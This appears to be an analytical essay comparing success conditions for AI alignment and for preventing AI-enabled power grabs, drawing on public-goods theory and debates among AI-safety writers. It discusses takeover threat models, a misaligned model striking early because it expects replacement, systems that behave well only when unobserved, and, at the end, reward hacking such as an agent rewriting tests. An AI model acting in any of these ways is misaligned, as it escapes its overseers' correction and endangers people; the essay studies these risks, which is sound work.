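# Must every actor succeed, or only the leader? Success conditions for AI alignment and for preventing AI-enabled power grabs

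## When one actor's success is enough and when everyone's is needed

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, so that it does not seek power of its own accord. Developers train a modern system on examples and feedback, rather than programming its goals directly, until it behaves well wherever they can check. But a system can pass those checks and still have learned something they did not intend. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but in systems that outperform people at strategy, hacking and weapons design, it could lead to an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems take control from humans.

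A power grab, in which a person or small group uses AI to illegitimately seize control of a state or more, requires no such failure. An AI system that follows instructions perfectly makes the attempt easier. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. The same person might have far stronger AI than everyone else, or train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. The attempt need not be large. The full report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

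Very capable AI could seize power for itself, if it is misaligned, or for the people who control it. Some defences work against both, such as audits of a system's goals and security against tampering. But the number of actors who must succeed may differ. If one careful company builds an aligned system well before anybody else, perhaps that system can protect the world from later, worse ones. A company that stops its own chief executive from seizing power, however, does not prevent a general or a rival executive from trying.

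### How separate efforts combine

Economists met the general form of this question in the theory of public goods. A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can exclude anybody; national defence is the usual example. The traditional theory added up what each person contributed. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described the sum as one rule among several. Write xᵢ for the contribution of person i, and X for the amount that everyone ends up with:

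- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), the formula that Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, restated when he corrected one of his diagrams.
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ).

He illustrates the weakest link with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dike, the whole island floods, so any extra height on the other dikes is wasted.

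Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an islander could build a dike around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. Brooks imagines a square island split between two owners. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and the border between them adds a third. By building 50% more dike, either owner can stay dry whatever the other does. Separate protection is wasteful, since it takes five side-lengths of dike in total and a joint ring takes four, but because it is possible, the lowest dike no longer determines whether everyone floods. So whether a problem has a weakest link depends partly on what it costs to protect yourself from a careless neighbour. For AI, the corresponding quantity is the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what a defender must spend to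 stop the attack.

Scott Barrett, an economist who works on cooperation between states, applied the three rules to real cases in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His clearest example of a weakest link is disease eradication, which fails if a single country does not eliminate the disease. The last endemic case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. According to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, smallpox would still be around if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated his contacts. The commentary also doubts whether the world could repeat the feat now that states such as Somalia have collapsed. Climate change mitigation follows the summation rule, since the atmosphere responds to total emissions, regardless of where they come from.

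Unlike eradication, deflecting an asteroid requires only one country to succeed for everybody to be saved. The commentary expresses confidence that some country would pay for the mission alone. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* expresses more doubt, because without coordination, leaders would rather let another country that could afford the mission pay for it.

Weakest-link problems are not always the hard ones. Every country did its part in eradicating smallpox, and about $100 million of international assistance produced savings of roughly $1.35 billion a year, though Barrett stresses how close the campaign came to failing. Weakest-link problems also give actors less reason to free-ride. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. If the other player contributes, contributing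 leaves you with 1 and shirking leaves you with 0, so you gain nothing by free-riding, although both players can still get stuck contributing nothing. Theory therefore predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in the laboratory.

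That reassurance applies better to misalignment than to power grabs. A developer that releases a misaligned system able to take over the world is among the victims, so it has a selfish reason to do its part, provided it believes in the danger. A would-be dictator wants prevention to fail, whereas no country stood to gain from keeping smallpox. Among Barrett's cases, defence against bioterrorism is a closer match, because a release in any one country endangers all the others and somebody is actively looking for the weakest defences. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* also covers "mutual restraint", agreement on what states ought not to do, in a separate chapter from weakest links. Preventing power grabs has much in common with mutual restraint, because it succeeds when people who could seize power don't.

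Several groups have described AI safety as a whole as a global public good. A company pays for its own precautions while everyone benefits, so each company and state has a reason to wait for others to pay. But calling AI safety a public good does not settle which of the rules applies. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) assigns different parts of the field to different rules. Shared standards for safety assessment call for combined effort. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are a weakest link, because unsafe development in any one place could put everyone at risk. A breakthrough in an area such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) is a best shot, because everyone can use it once one team finds it.

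Discovering how to align a powerful system is a best-shot problem, but each developer must apply the discovery itself. Doing so may carry an alignment tax, meaning extra cost, delay or lost performance compared with building the unaligned version. The discovery also may not be shared freely. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety research also improves capabilities, which gives states a reason to keep it from their rivals.

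### The most capable actor and the most careful one

Hirshleifer's rules do not quite fit the usual claim about alignment, which is that the leader, meaning whoever has the most capable AI, has to get it right. Under a best-shot rule, the outcome depends on the most careful actor, which may be a different company.

Suppose five developers have different chances of aligning their systems: 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the outcome depended on the best effort, the world would almost certainly be safe. If it depends on the leader, the chance of safety could be any of the five numbers, and there is some reason to expect a low one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which precautions slow a developer down and only the winner's level of safety determines whether disaster follows. In a race like that, a developer that skips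 precautions is more likely to win. The leader might then be the developer with a 0.6 chance, and a more careful rival in third place would not reduce the risk.

So it helps to define the possible success conditions by who has to succeed:

- **Leading-actor condition:** the most capable actor's success solves the problem, whatever the others do.
- **Weakest-link condition:** the problem remains until every actor able to cause the harm gets it right or somebody stops that actor.
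- **Threshold condition:** success by actors who hold a large enough share of total capability solves the problem.

The words "whatever the others do" are an important part of the leading-actor condition, because aligning the leader's AI does not change the goals of a rival's misaligned AI. For the leader's success to be enough, the leader must be able to contain the rival's system or prevent its construction, or the rival must copy the leader's methods in time.

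The threshold condition lies between the other two. *Success without dignity* describes a world that meets it: aligning roughly human-level AI turns out to be cheap and easy, and aligned systems so outnumber misaligned ones that humanity is in a good position to deal with the rest. In economics, *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) studies similar intermediate cases, "weaker link" and "better shot" goods, of which Hirshleifer's two rules are the extremes. The threshold for AI is cruder. It is the point in the balance of capability beyond which the careful actors can hold off the others.

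### What the number of actors does to the odds

Take five developers, each with a probability of 0.1 of failing, and assume for now that the failures are independent. The leader succeeds with probability 0.9. All five succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.59. In general, if actor i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that everyone succeeds is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

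which becomes (1 − p)ⁿ when all the actors are alike. With ten such actors it falls to 0.35, and with twenty to 0.12. To bring the five-developer figure back up to 0.9, each developer would have to cut its own chance of failure from 10% to about 2%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and probably a wrong one for alignment. If all five developers use the same training method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance that all succeed is 0.9, the same as for the leader alone. Hirshleifer's island is similar, because every dike faces the same sea level, so if the lowest holds, they all hold. At the other extreme, if no two developers ever fail together, the chance that all succeed drops to 0.5. With five developers at 10% risk each, the chance that all succeed can therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

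A threshold can produce either end of the scale. Let the leader hold 40% of total capability and the four others 15% each, with the same independent 10% risk of failure:

| Share that careful actors must hold | Who has to succeed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | The leader, or any three of the others | 0.99 |
| Two-thirds | The leader and at least two others | 0.90 |
| 90% | All five | 0.59 |

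The numbers are invented, but they show that there need not be a sharp line between problems where only the leader must succeed and problems where everyone must. A threshold problem becomes a weakest-link problem if a small share of capability is enough to do the damage.

### The argument that power grabs are the harder problem

All this suggests a short argument about which of the two problems is more tractable, that is, easier to make progress on:

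1. To solve alignment, only the leading actor has to succeed.
2. To prevent power grabs, every actor capable of one has to refrain or be unable to carry it out.
3. Therefore preventing power grabs is harder.

*The Alignment Trap*, an essay on AI safety as a path to power, makes a claim similar to the second premise, that defenders "must succeed everywhere" while attackers have to succeed only once. This asymmetry is familiar from computer security and terrorism.

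Either premise can be denied. Otto Barten rejects the first in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI*, because he thinks humanity is safe only if "no-one, ever" can build a powerful unaligned AI. One aligned system would be enough only if its owner used it for a pivotal act, an action that prevents anyone from building dangerous AI afterwards, and Barten saw no sign that the AI companies were planning one. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the related worry that the people in charge of the first aligned system may not dare to stop the others, and that self-improving AI may then spread until a disaster occurs. If these arguments are right, alignment also requires every actor to succeed, and the supposed contrast with power grabs disappears.

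The second premise can be challenged from the opposite direction. An executive who uses AI to try to seize a country will face other people who also have AI. If they can defeat the attempt, preventing power grabs is a threshold problem, and it can be solved even if some people attempt one. Or perhaps only the most capable project could carry out a power grab, in which case the leader is again the only actor that matters.

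Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that success be about equally hard for each actor in the two problems. Suppose the leader has a 50% chance of aligning its system, while each of five potential usurpers has a 1% chance of getting away with a grab. Then preventing power grabs has about a 95% chance of success, higher than alignment's, even though it takes five successes rather than one. The comparison therefore depends on the difficulty per actor as well as the number of actors, and nobody has good figures for the difficulty. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, says it is too early to tell how tractable it is to prevent AI-enabled power concentration. One reason for hope it gives is that almost everyone, including most powerful people, stands to lose from such concentration. But people who seek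 power may be able to remove the safeguards that stand in their way, and a safeguard against one actor can help another. For example, more government oversight of AI companies may make a grab by a company harder and a grab by officials easier. The formula above misses this last effect because it treats each actor's risk as fixed.

The argument has two ambiguities. The first is what counts as an actor. Alignment usually depends on what a company or a state programme builds, so there may be only a handful of relevant actors. But a power grab can begin with one person, and a single company contains a chief executive, a board, and engineers with access to the training code. A country adds a head of state and a military command. If a thousand people each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding at a power grab, the chance that none succeeded would be only 0.37. Counting companies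 in one problem and people in the other would make power grabs look like the harder problem almost by definition.

The other ambiguity is how long success has to last. Barten's "ever" sets no time limit, which makes the condition hard to meet. An actor with a 1% risk of failure each year has a 0.61 chance of getting through fifty years without failing, the same as the chance that five such actors all get through ten. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding actors, so a problem that only the leader has to solve can still be a weakest-link problem over time if the leader has to solve it again with every new system.

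## The case that only the leading developer must solve alignment

The leader's success is enough only if it also protects people from the systems that other developers build later. The leader's aligned AI might grow so far ahead that no later system could do much harm, which would require a head start and very fast growth. It might only keep pace, doing for humans whatever its rivals do for themselves. Aligned systems would then need to be about as effective as misaligned ones and together control far more resources. Or later developers might copy the leader's methods, so that no misaligned rival appears. Those methods would have to be available to everyone and have so few drawbacks that nobody is tempted to leave them out.

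### Outgrowing later rivals

Otto Barten's *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argued for restricting everyone's access to dangerous AI. One commenter replied that aligned AI could defend against misaligned latecomers. In the commenter's scenario, a system "aligned enough to do AI research and operate industry and security forces" could push its own technology to the frontier and then build up an industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. A misaligned AI built later might catch up technologically, but it would face an opponent with vastly more factories, energy and computers. No state would lose territory, although governments might regard the expansion as a breach of the Outer Space Treaty unless they agreed to revise it.

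The value of a head start depends on how fast the economies grow. Suppose two AI-run economies start at the same size and grow at the same rate, but one starts five years after the other. The older economy will always be 32 times as large if they double every year, but only about 1.2 times as large if they double every twenty years, which is closer to how the world economy grows now. So a few years' lead is decisive only if AI makes growth explosive, or if the first economy takes resources that the second then can't have.

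Size alone doesn't stop a small attacker with a terrible weapon, so the commenter goes through the weapons:

- **Biological weapons:** physical barriers, detection and sterilisation could block them completely.
- **Cyberattacks:** a rich defender can find, with high probability, any software flaw that a poor attacker could find, and can build very secure systems.
- **Nuclear weapons:** a defender could field millions of drones and interceptors for each attempted attack, and people could live far apart in space or keep backups of their minds.
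- **Something worse:** if physics allows one small actor to destroy a whole civilisation, the larger civilisation will discover this first, and can then ban the technology by treaty or by force.

The commenter gives no cost estimates for any of this, and much of it relies on technology that nobody has. The claim about software is the easiest to believe, because searching for flaws favors whoever can search hardest. But a known flaw can stay unfixed in many systems for years. In *Six thoughts on AI safety*, Boaz Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for verifying data. Its weaknesses were known in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who was writing for himself, is on the optimistic side of this debate, but he still thinks that better methods of discovering vulnerabilities would help little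 without a way to deliver secure updates.

Barten answered the commenter with two objections. The first is that an AI that does what humans want will not build an industrial base in space until humans are ready for one, and he doesn't expect them to be ready for a long time. Most people would be frightened to watch something grow more powerful than they are, however often the company that made it insisted that it shared their values, and they would want to rein it in. Even if experts thought the expansion was necessary, any remotely democratic plan would still require somebody to persuade the public or its leaders.

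The commenter agreed that the choices would look frightening but doubted that fear of disaster would outweigh the desire to get there first. Both will grow as AI becomes visibly more powerful, and so far the desire to be first has tended to prevail. Explosive growth could also upset nuclear deterrence, since a country with enough advanced industry might be able to disarm its rivals safely. Its rivals would know this, and governments would then have to choose between deals they can verify and rapid expansion of their own.

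This is a reasonable answer to the prediction that the public would refuse. It doesn't show that the expansion would be peaceful or that voters would have agreed to it. It also makes the leader's position seem much more dangerous, because an AI project that could disarm nuclear powers would give whoever controls it the means to seize power.

Barten's other objection is that AI might become able to take over the world before it can build a large industrial base in space. If so, the leader's aligned system could still be years from its invulnerable position when somebody else's misaligned system attacks. The leader would then need a lead at least as long as the time between the two capabilities, or some other defence in the meantime.

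*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 Existential Risk Observatory analysis by Barten and Sammy Martin, describes how the early attack might happen. A system that is superhuman at hacking, but only about as good as a person at long-term planning, might attempt a "blitz" during development or shortly afterwards, even at poor odds. The analysis quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that a model expecting its developer to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance.

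But a premature attack is also easier to defeat, and the capability needed for takeover is not fixed. Barten has suggested raising it on purpose by making the internet harder to hack, taking weapons offline, and not having everyone depend on the same operating system. AI could help with this. If defences improved quickly enough, AI might never reach the level needed for takeover. He treats this as an extreme case, but it is close to what his critic predicted, and it doesn't require factories in space.

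### Keeping pace with rivals

The argument for keeping pace borrows strategy-stealing, an idea from the mathematics of games. It applies to games in which an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player in such a game had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

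In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to AI. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans controlling similar resources, possibly with help from aligned AI, has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that they can decide later what to use the influence for. This matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, while an unaligned AI may have known its goal from the start.

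The assumption supports an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Let a misaligned AI control 1% of the world's resources while humans control the other 99%. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry all 100 parties should expect the same share x of the total, and

100x = 1, so x = 1/100.

The 99 human groups together expect 99% of the influence over the future, the same share they started with. When the AI makes money, for instance, an aligned system can run the same business and pay the profits into a different account.

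Under the strategy-stealing assumption, the leader does not need to stay far ahead or stop others from building misaligned AI. But strategy-stealing only lets humans keep the share of resources that aligned systems start with. If the leader holds 40% of the world's resources and misaligned systems hold the rest, humans keep 40%. The argument therefore supports requiring that aligned systems hold a large enough share of resources, and the leader can meet that threshold alone only if it is far larger than everyone else combined.

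Christiano presented the assumption as a premise to examine, and much of his essay is about how it could fail. Most obviously, alignment could fail or make systems less capable, so that an unaligned AI can think of things an aligned one can't. People are also fragile, so an AI can threaten to kill them, and they may have no equally effective threat in return. People may also care less about the distant future than the AI does. Christiano thought this would give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. In the discussion under the essay, he added that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

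Wei Dai, who wrote many of the comments, thought the list missed a deeper difficulty. Researchers often hope to build corrigible AI, which accepts correction and defers to its user. But users make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with their mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a goal without interference. Some strategies may also be too subtle for the user to understand, and it is unclear how a corrigible AI could copy those.

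Christiano replied that deference need not be so narrow. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, a user could tell it to make money and keep that money under the user's control, or even to acquire influence that the user can later direct. The AI would judge which resources were worth having, and would know as much about that as any unaligned AI. Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences when he argued that the system would be safe, and on broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano denied this and said he meant the preferences people would have on reflection. Another participant then listed six senses in which a preference could be "short-term", but the discussion did not settle the matter.

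This dispute affects what the leader has to achieve. Even a perfectly aligned system may lose to one that doesn't wait for approval of every step, if it has to wait itself. For strategy-stealing to work, developers must be able to trust their AI with wide discretion over money, research and perhaps security. The argument of the commenter who answered Barten also depended on such trust. He thought people wanted to ban other developers' AI, even after someone had built an aligned system, because they expected that nobody would be able to trust AI that far for a long time.

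Barak reaches a similar conclusion to Christiano's with a simpler argument. The damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak suggests measuring intelligence, very roughly, in units of computing power, some of which goes to attack and some to defence. Societies keep order because they spend far more on defence and policing than criminals and rogue states spend on attacks. If AI amplifies both sides, the ratio of defence to attack needed for safety may change, but he sees no reason for it to become infinite.

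One critic replied in the essay's comments that the ratio can be finite and still out of reach. Deflecting an asteroid takes finite effort, but more than humanity in 1825 could have mustered in a few years. Advanced AI might produce many dangerous technologies in quick succession, and defenders would need to counter each one in time. Barak conceded that safety was not guaranteed. He had in mind misaligned systems that were completely dominated, as North Korea is by the United States, rather than a near-even match like the one between the US and Russian nuclear arsenals.

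That condition is demanding. If humans hold 99% of the resources, strategy-stealing would give them 99% of the influence, but the remaining 1% could still fund a catastrophe if one inexpensive weapon is enough. The Existential Risk Observatory uses the term "single domain theorem" for the claim that an attacker defeats the whole defence by winning in any one domain sufficient for takeover. This follows from the definition, so the open question is whether such a domain exists. Another of Barak's commenters thought that humans could plausibly win a war against a misaligned AI, and that defence might not be at a great disadvantage even at the limits of technology. But staying safe from engineered diseases might then mean living in sealed laboratories.

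The law also constrains aligned AI more than misaligned AI. A misaligned AI can spread to hacked servers and hire people with stolen money, while an aligned AI answers to people whom a court can punish. Barten and Martin argue that a company's defensive AI might have no right to interfere with someone else's system, and that perhaps only an official police AI could do so without the owner's consent, and only after the system had broken the law. They acknowledge that the lawful side also has advantages, such as public trust, legitimate funds and the cooperation of the authorities. A developer could also hand its aligned AI to a government, which has more legal freedom to act, but this would give more power to officials, who are among the people who might attempt a power grab.

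### Spreading the solution

The leader's AI would not have to fight misaligned rivals if later developers also built aligned systems. Their systems are likely to resemble the leader's, because a developer who enters the race late and sees a method that works will probably copy most of it, which is cheaper and less risky than inventing another. Nearly every developer also wants an AI that does what it is told. On this view, AI systems are likely to be either all aligned or all misaligned.

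Another reason, from a commenter on Barak's essay, is that the most powerful AI could copy itself until it occupied most of the available computing power. AIs would then be far more alike than humans are. But the same commenter points out that if developers fail to align one system, they will probably fail with the others for the same reason. Similarity therefore makes it almost as likely that all developers succeed as that the leader does, but it doesn't make the leader more likely to succeed.

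The alignment tax weakens this argument. If the leader's alignment work did nothing for everyday performance, a competitor could leave it out. How likely that is depends on how closely the work is tied to the rest of training. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some respects and much more useful, so competitors already have a reason to do it. Months of testing for hidden goals, by contrast, delay the product, and customers won't notice if the developer skips them.

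A developer might copy only the part of an alignment method that helps it sell its model. Good behaviour in ordinary use is enough for a profitable product, and developers can get it by penalising the bad behaviour they observe. This may not be enough to make a system safe if it could overpower its developers, because the same penalties could teach it to misbehave only when nobody can stop it. Such a system could look as well-behaved to its users as a safe one.

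Even if alignment takes only a little extra work, it is a problem if every developer has to do it, because each additional developer is another that might skip it. This is much less worrying if aligned systems can hold off one or two misaligned ones. The solution then doesn't have to reach every developer, as long as it reaches enough of them to keep misaligned systems heavily outnumbered.

Market pressure might lower the tax. Barak regards safety as a capability like any other, which people will pay more for as they use AI in more important settings. But he doesn't think this will happen fast enough without deliberate effort. Commercial aviation had strong incentives to avoid crashes, but took fifty years to reduce deaths per distance travelled by roughly a factor of a hundred. He expected AI to become superhuman in a growing number of areas within a few years.

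Reducing the alignment tax won't help with a developer that wants to do harm. Barak accepts that someone could instruct a perfectly obedient AI to cause as much damage as possible, and in that case he relies on everyone else's AI being stronger.

Spreading the leader's alignment method increases the benefit if it works, but also the harm if it fails, because systems that share a flaw may not check one another. Barten, writing about a future in which AIs hold many important jobs, expected them to check one another because their goals would differ. If an AI chief executive ran a factory in a way that endangered people, an AI journalist would have reason to report it and an AI policymaker would have reason to act. But if all three systems came from the same training method and had the same hidden flaw, they might not oppose each other.

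### What a careful leader would do with its lead

None of this happens automatically when a company aligns its system. The company must still decide when to deploy it and what to use it for, which is known as the deployment problem. If it moves too fast, it may release a system that only appears to be aligned, but if it moves too slowly, a less careful rival may overtake it. The aim is for careful actors to be collectively able, at every stage, to keep careless ones from deploying misaligned systems or to keep those systems from causing a catastrophe.

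A leader could use some of its lead for further safety work. It might begin with limited systems without large-scale goals, and use them to do alignment research and to check other AIs for dangerous behaviour. It could publish safety techniques while guarding its model weights, since a thief would have the system without its developers' caution. It is harder to decide whether to publish research that improves both safety and capabilities.

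The leading developer could also try to show rivals how dangerous their systems are, for example by training a weak model to display the behaviour that people fear. Barten's critic thought such demonstrations might do more than anything else to change government policy, because doubt about the size of the risk is the main obstacle to strict regulation. Barten disagreed because, in his experience of the public debate, people readily believe that AI might not share their goals but doubt that it will soon be powerful enough to take over.

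Rivals who are persuaded still need a way to slow down together. Two companies might both prefer to be careful and yet race because each expects the other to. They could agree to share safety information or even merge, as long as they didn't break competition law. Governments could watch for dangerous projects and stop them. Meanwhile, the leader would deploy its system as soon as it was confident in it, to repair security flaws and compete with misaligned systems for money and allies.

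Much of this depends on other people's cooperation, and companies have little commercial incentive to do most of it. Reaching the frontier is therefore not enough for a company to meet the leading-actor condition. Anthropic has long justified building frontier models by arguing that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. That is a reason to expect more careful developers among the most capable ones. But their systems could protect everyone from the rest only if these developers had a substantial lead or enough careful companies acted together.

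Barak also doubts that a lead will give a developer a separate period for safety work. Many companies in many countries are developing AI, and its abilities improve unevenly, so he expects no moment when somebody has an AI that is an expert safety researcher and nobody has yet deployed dangerous agents. He thinks that by the time AI is superhuman at safety research, people will already be using it where it can do great harm. He wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety at all times, rather than plan to work on safety first and everything else later.

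## The case that every developer must solve alignment

A very intelligent AI might be harmless by design. An oracle would only answer questions, and a satisficer would stop working once a result was good enough. Otto Barten objects that neither would stop another developer from building a system that pursues its goal without limit. He calls this the evolutionary nature of the problem. Developers will try many designs over time, and a single design that spreads and seizes resources matters more than any number of designs that don't.

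In 2023 Barten saw three ways to be safe in such a world. First, the first aligned system could carry out a pivotal act. The usual example is melting all the GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI, and Barten added that the system might have to keep melting new ones forever. Second, governments could restrict hardware or data so that reckless developers, or all developers, never get access to dangerous AI. Third, defence could turn out to be easier than attack, so that aligned systems might protect people from unaligned ones indefinitely. He acknowledged that there may be other ways and that these three overlap. For example, a pivotal act carried out by a state would be an extreme and illegal kind of regulation.

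He goes further and argues that, unless somebody performs a pivotal act, aligning an AI creates a lot of value but does not reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Governments would have to keep dangerous AI away from reckless developers whether or not careful ones had solved alignment. If governments could do that, they could also keep it away from the careful developers, and then nobody would need to solve alignment. He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation and leave alignment to industry.

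This goes too far. Let q be the probability that the leader's own system takes over, and r the probability that somebody else's system does so later if the leader's does not. Humanity avoids both disasters with probability

(1 − q)(1 − r).

Suppose alignment work cuts q from 0.3 to zero. If r is 0.9, the chance of avoiding both rises only from 7% to 10%. If r is 0.5, it rises from 35% to 50%. Barten's conclusion holds only if r is almost 1, and even then the leader's success gives others more time. Because the two factors multiply, alignment work is worth more when regulation restrains the other developers, and regulation is worth more when the developers it permits are safe. The regulation Barten describes might well exempt a few companies that the authorities trust, and whether they deserve that trust depends on whether their AI is aligned.

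Alignment may also reduce r. One reader replied to Barten that even a single aligned AI could help detect and stop others, which would make the world much safer without removing the risk completely. Barten answered that stopping an existing misaligned system comes down to the contest between attack and defence. He counted preventing people from building one as AI-assisted regulation, because it would mean overriding their wishes, which only a state could do lawfully. He called this a realistic option that might reduce the risk somewhat, but thought that getting the regulation in place was more urgent than developing a far-fetched way to enforce it.

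After that concession, Barten can no longer say that alignment does nothing about existential risk, but he can still argue that the leader's success is not enough by itself and that regulation is a better use of effort. His argument for regulation depends on his predictions that attack will beat defence and that states are more likely to coordinate than a developer is to align a superintelligence in time and use it for a pivotal act.

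### Why well-behaved AI may be a poor defender

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, supports Barten's pessimism about defence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) Byrnes argues that powerful, good AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act.

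Biological weapons show why attack might be easier than defense. An attacker needs one pathogen that spreads well, while a defender may need detectors, protective equipment and vaccines for billions of people. Some of these must be ready before the attack, so even a much richer defender can be too late.

The lack of trust is harder to fix with money. An aligned AI might conclude that a data centre abroad is running a dangerous system, and recommend disabling it within the hour. The AI's owners couldn't check its reasoning that fast. Doing so would be illegal and might start a war, and a misaligned AI could make the same recommendation to remove a competitor. Careful owners would probably refuse. They are also the most likely to have an aligned AI, so the systems that could defend everybody may be under the tightest restrictions.

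The two sides also differ in how much damage they will accept. A system that cares nothing for people could start an epidemic, or provoke a war between nuclear powers, to weaken the institutions that might stop it. A defender who wants people to survive, with a working economy and some freedom, can't do the same. Cutting off a continent's electricity might stop a rogue AI, but hospitals and water pumps need that electricity too. This advantage is smaller for an early rogue system, which would itself depend heavily on power stations, chip factories and human workers.

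Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options he sees are extreme, and he thinks people are unlikely to take any of them: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a massive defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe, or entrusting the defence to friendly AGIs that do not accept correction from humans. An AGI that accepts no correction could act quickly, but its developers would have no way to fix a mistake in its goals. If Byrnes is right, the leader's task is harder, since an AGI that behaves well because people can overrule it may be safe for its owner but useless for defence.

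How much this matters depends on how strong the rogue system is. If defenders have a thousand times its resources, they can act slowly and within the law and still stop it. People can also come to trust their own AI more, especially after a scare. If an early misaligned system attacks before it is strong enough to win, which the Existential Risk Observatory thinks is plausible, its failure could persuade people to give their own AI more freedom to act. But they would be deciding under pressure, with little time to check whether that AI was trustworthy.

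### Shared failures and careless developers

If good AI can't reliably stop bad AI, safety depends on how many developers might build bad AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) expects that number to grow. Once some actors can build AI that plans strategically and outperforms people at important tasks, he argues, more and more others will be able to as well, unless somebody actively prevents it. He expects that these actors will probably differ a lot in their beliefs, values and incentives.

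Carlsmith points out that developers' failures will be correlated, partly because they all face the same technical problem. If alignment is easy, they may all succeed without special care. If success also takes caution and a sense of responsibility, the number of developers matters, because some will lack them.

A small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows the effect. Let c be the probability that alignment is easy enough for every developer to succeed. If it isn't, each of n developers fails independently with probability p. Then the chance that all of them succeed is

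c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ.

If c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, any single developer succeeds with probability 0.9, as in the earlier examples. All five succeed with probability 0.81, and all twenty with probability 0.80. With fully independent failures, those probabilities were 0.59 and 0.12. Correlation therefore makes having many developers much less risky, but it concentrates nearly all the risk in the case where alignment is hard. Five developers then have only a 3% chance of all succeeding. Cutting the number of developers from twenty to five would barely raise the overall probability that all succeed, while cutting it from five to one would raise it by nine percentage points.

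Carlsmith lists several reasons a developer might be the one that fails. It might be overconfident about its own system or dismiss the damage it could do. It might tolerate more risk than others, care more about profit or power than about harm to society, or operate where no regulator or court can reach it. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction for something of uncertain value is often the bidder who overestimated it most. Similarly, if many developers look at ambiguous evidence about the same kind of system, the first to deploy it is likely to be one that underestimated the danger.

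The careless developer might also be the most capable one, because skimping on alignment lets it advance faster, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Its rivals can skimp on alignment too, or deploy a system that fails their own standards because they expect a competitor's system to be worse. If they do neither, the least cautious developers may increasingly have the strongest systems.

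But Carlsmith doesn't treat this as inevitable. Responsible developers often have more money and talent. Drug companies also race to be first, but they don't seem to compete by abandoning safety, perhaps because regulators, courts and customers won't let them. Developers also have little reason to deploy an obviously disobedient AI. Carlsmith worries most about a misaligned system that behaves well enough to be useful and therefore passes its tests.

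He adds that many systems could together cause catastrophe by pushing humanity out of power, without any one developer failing spectacularly. Each system might do only limited harm, so deploying it looks reasonable to its owner. This is closer to Hirshleifer's summation rule than to his weakest-link rule.

### How unevenly developers succeed today

Nobody can yet measure how likely a model is to attempt a takeover, but researchers have measured a milder failure, reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

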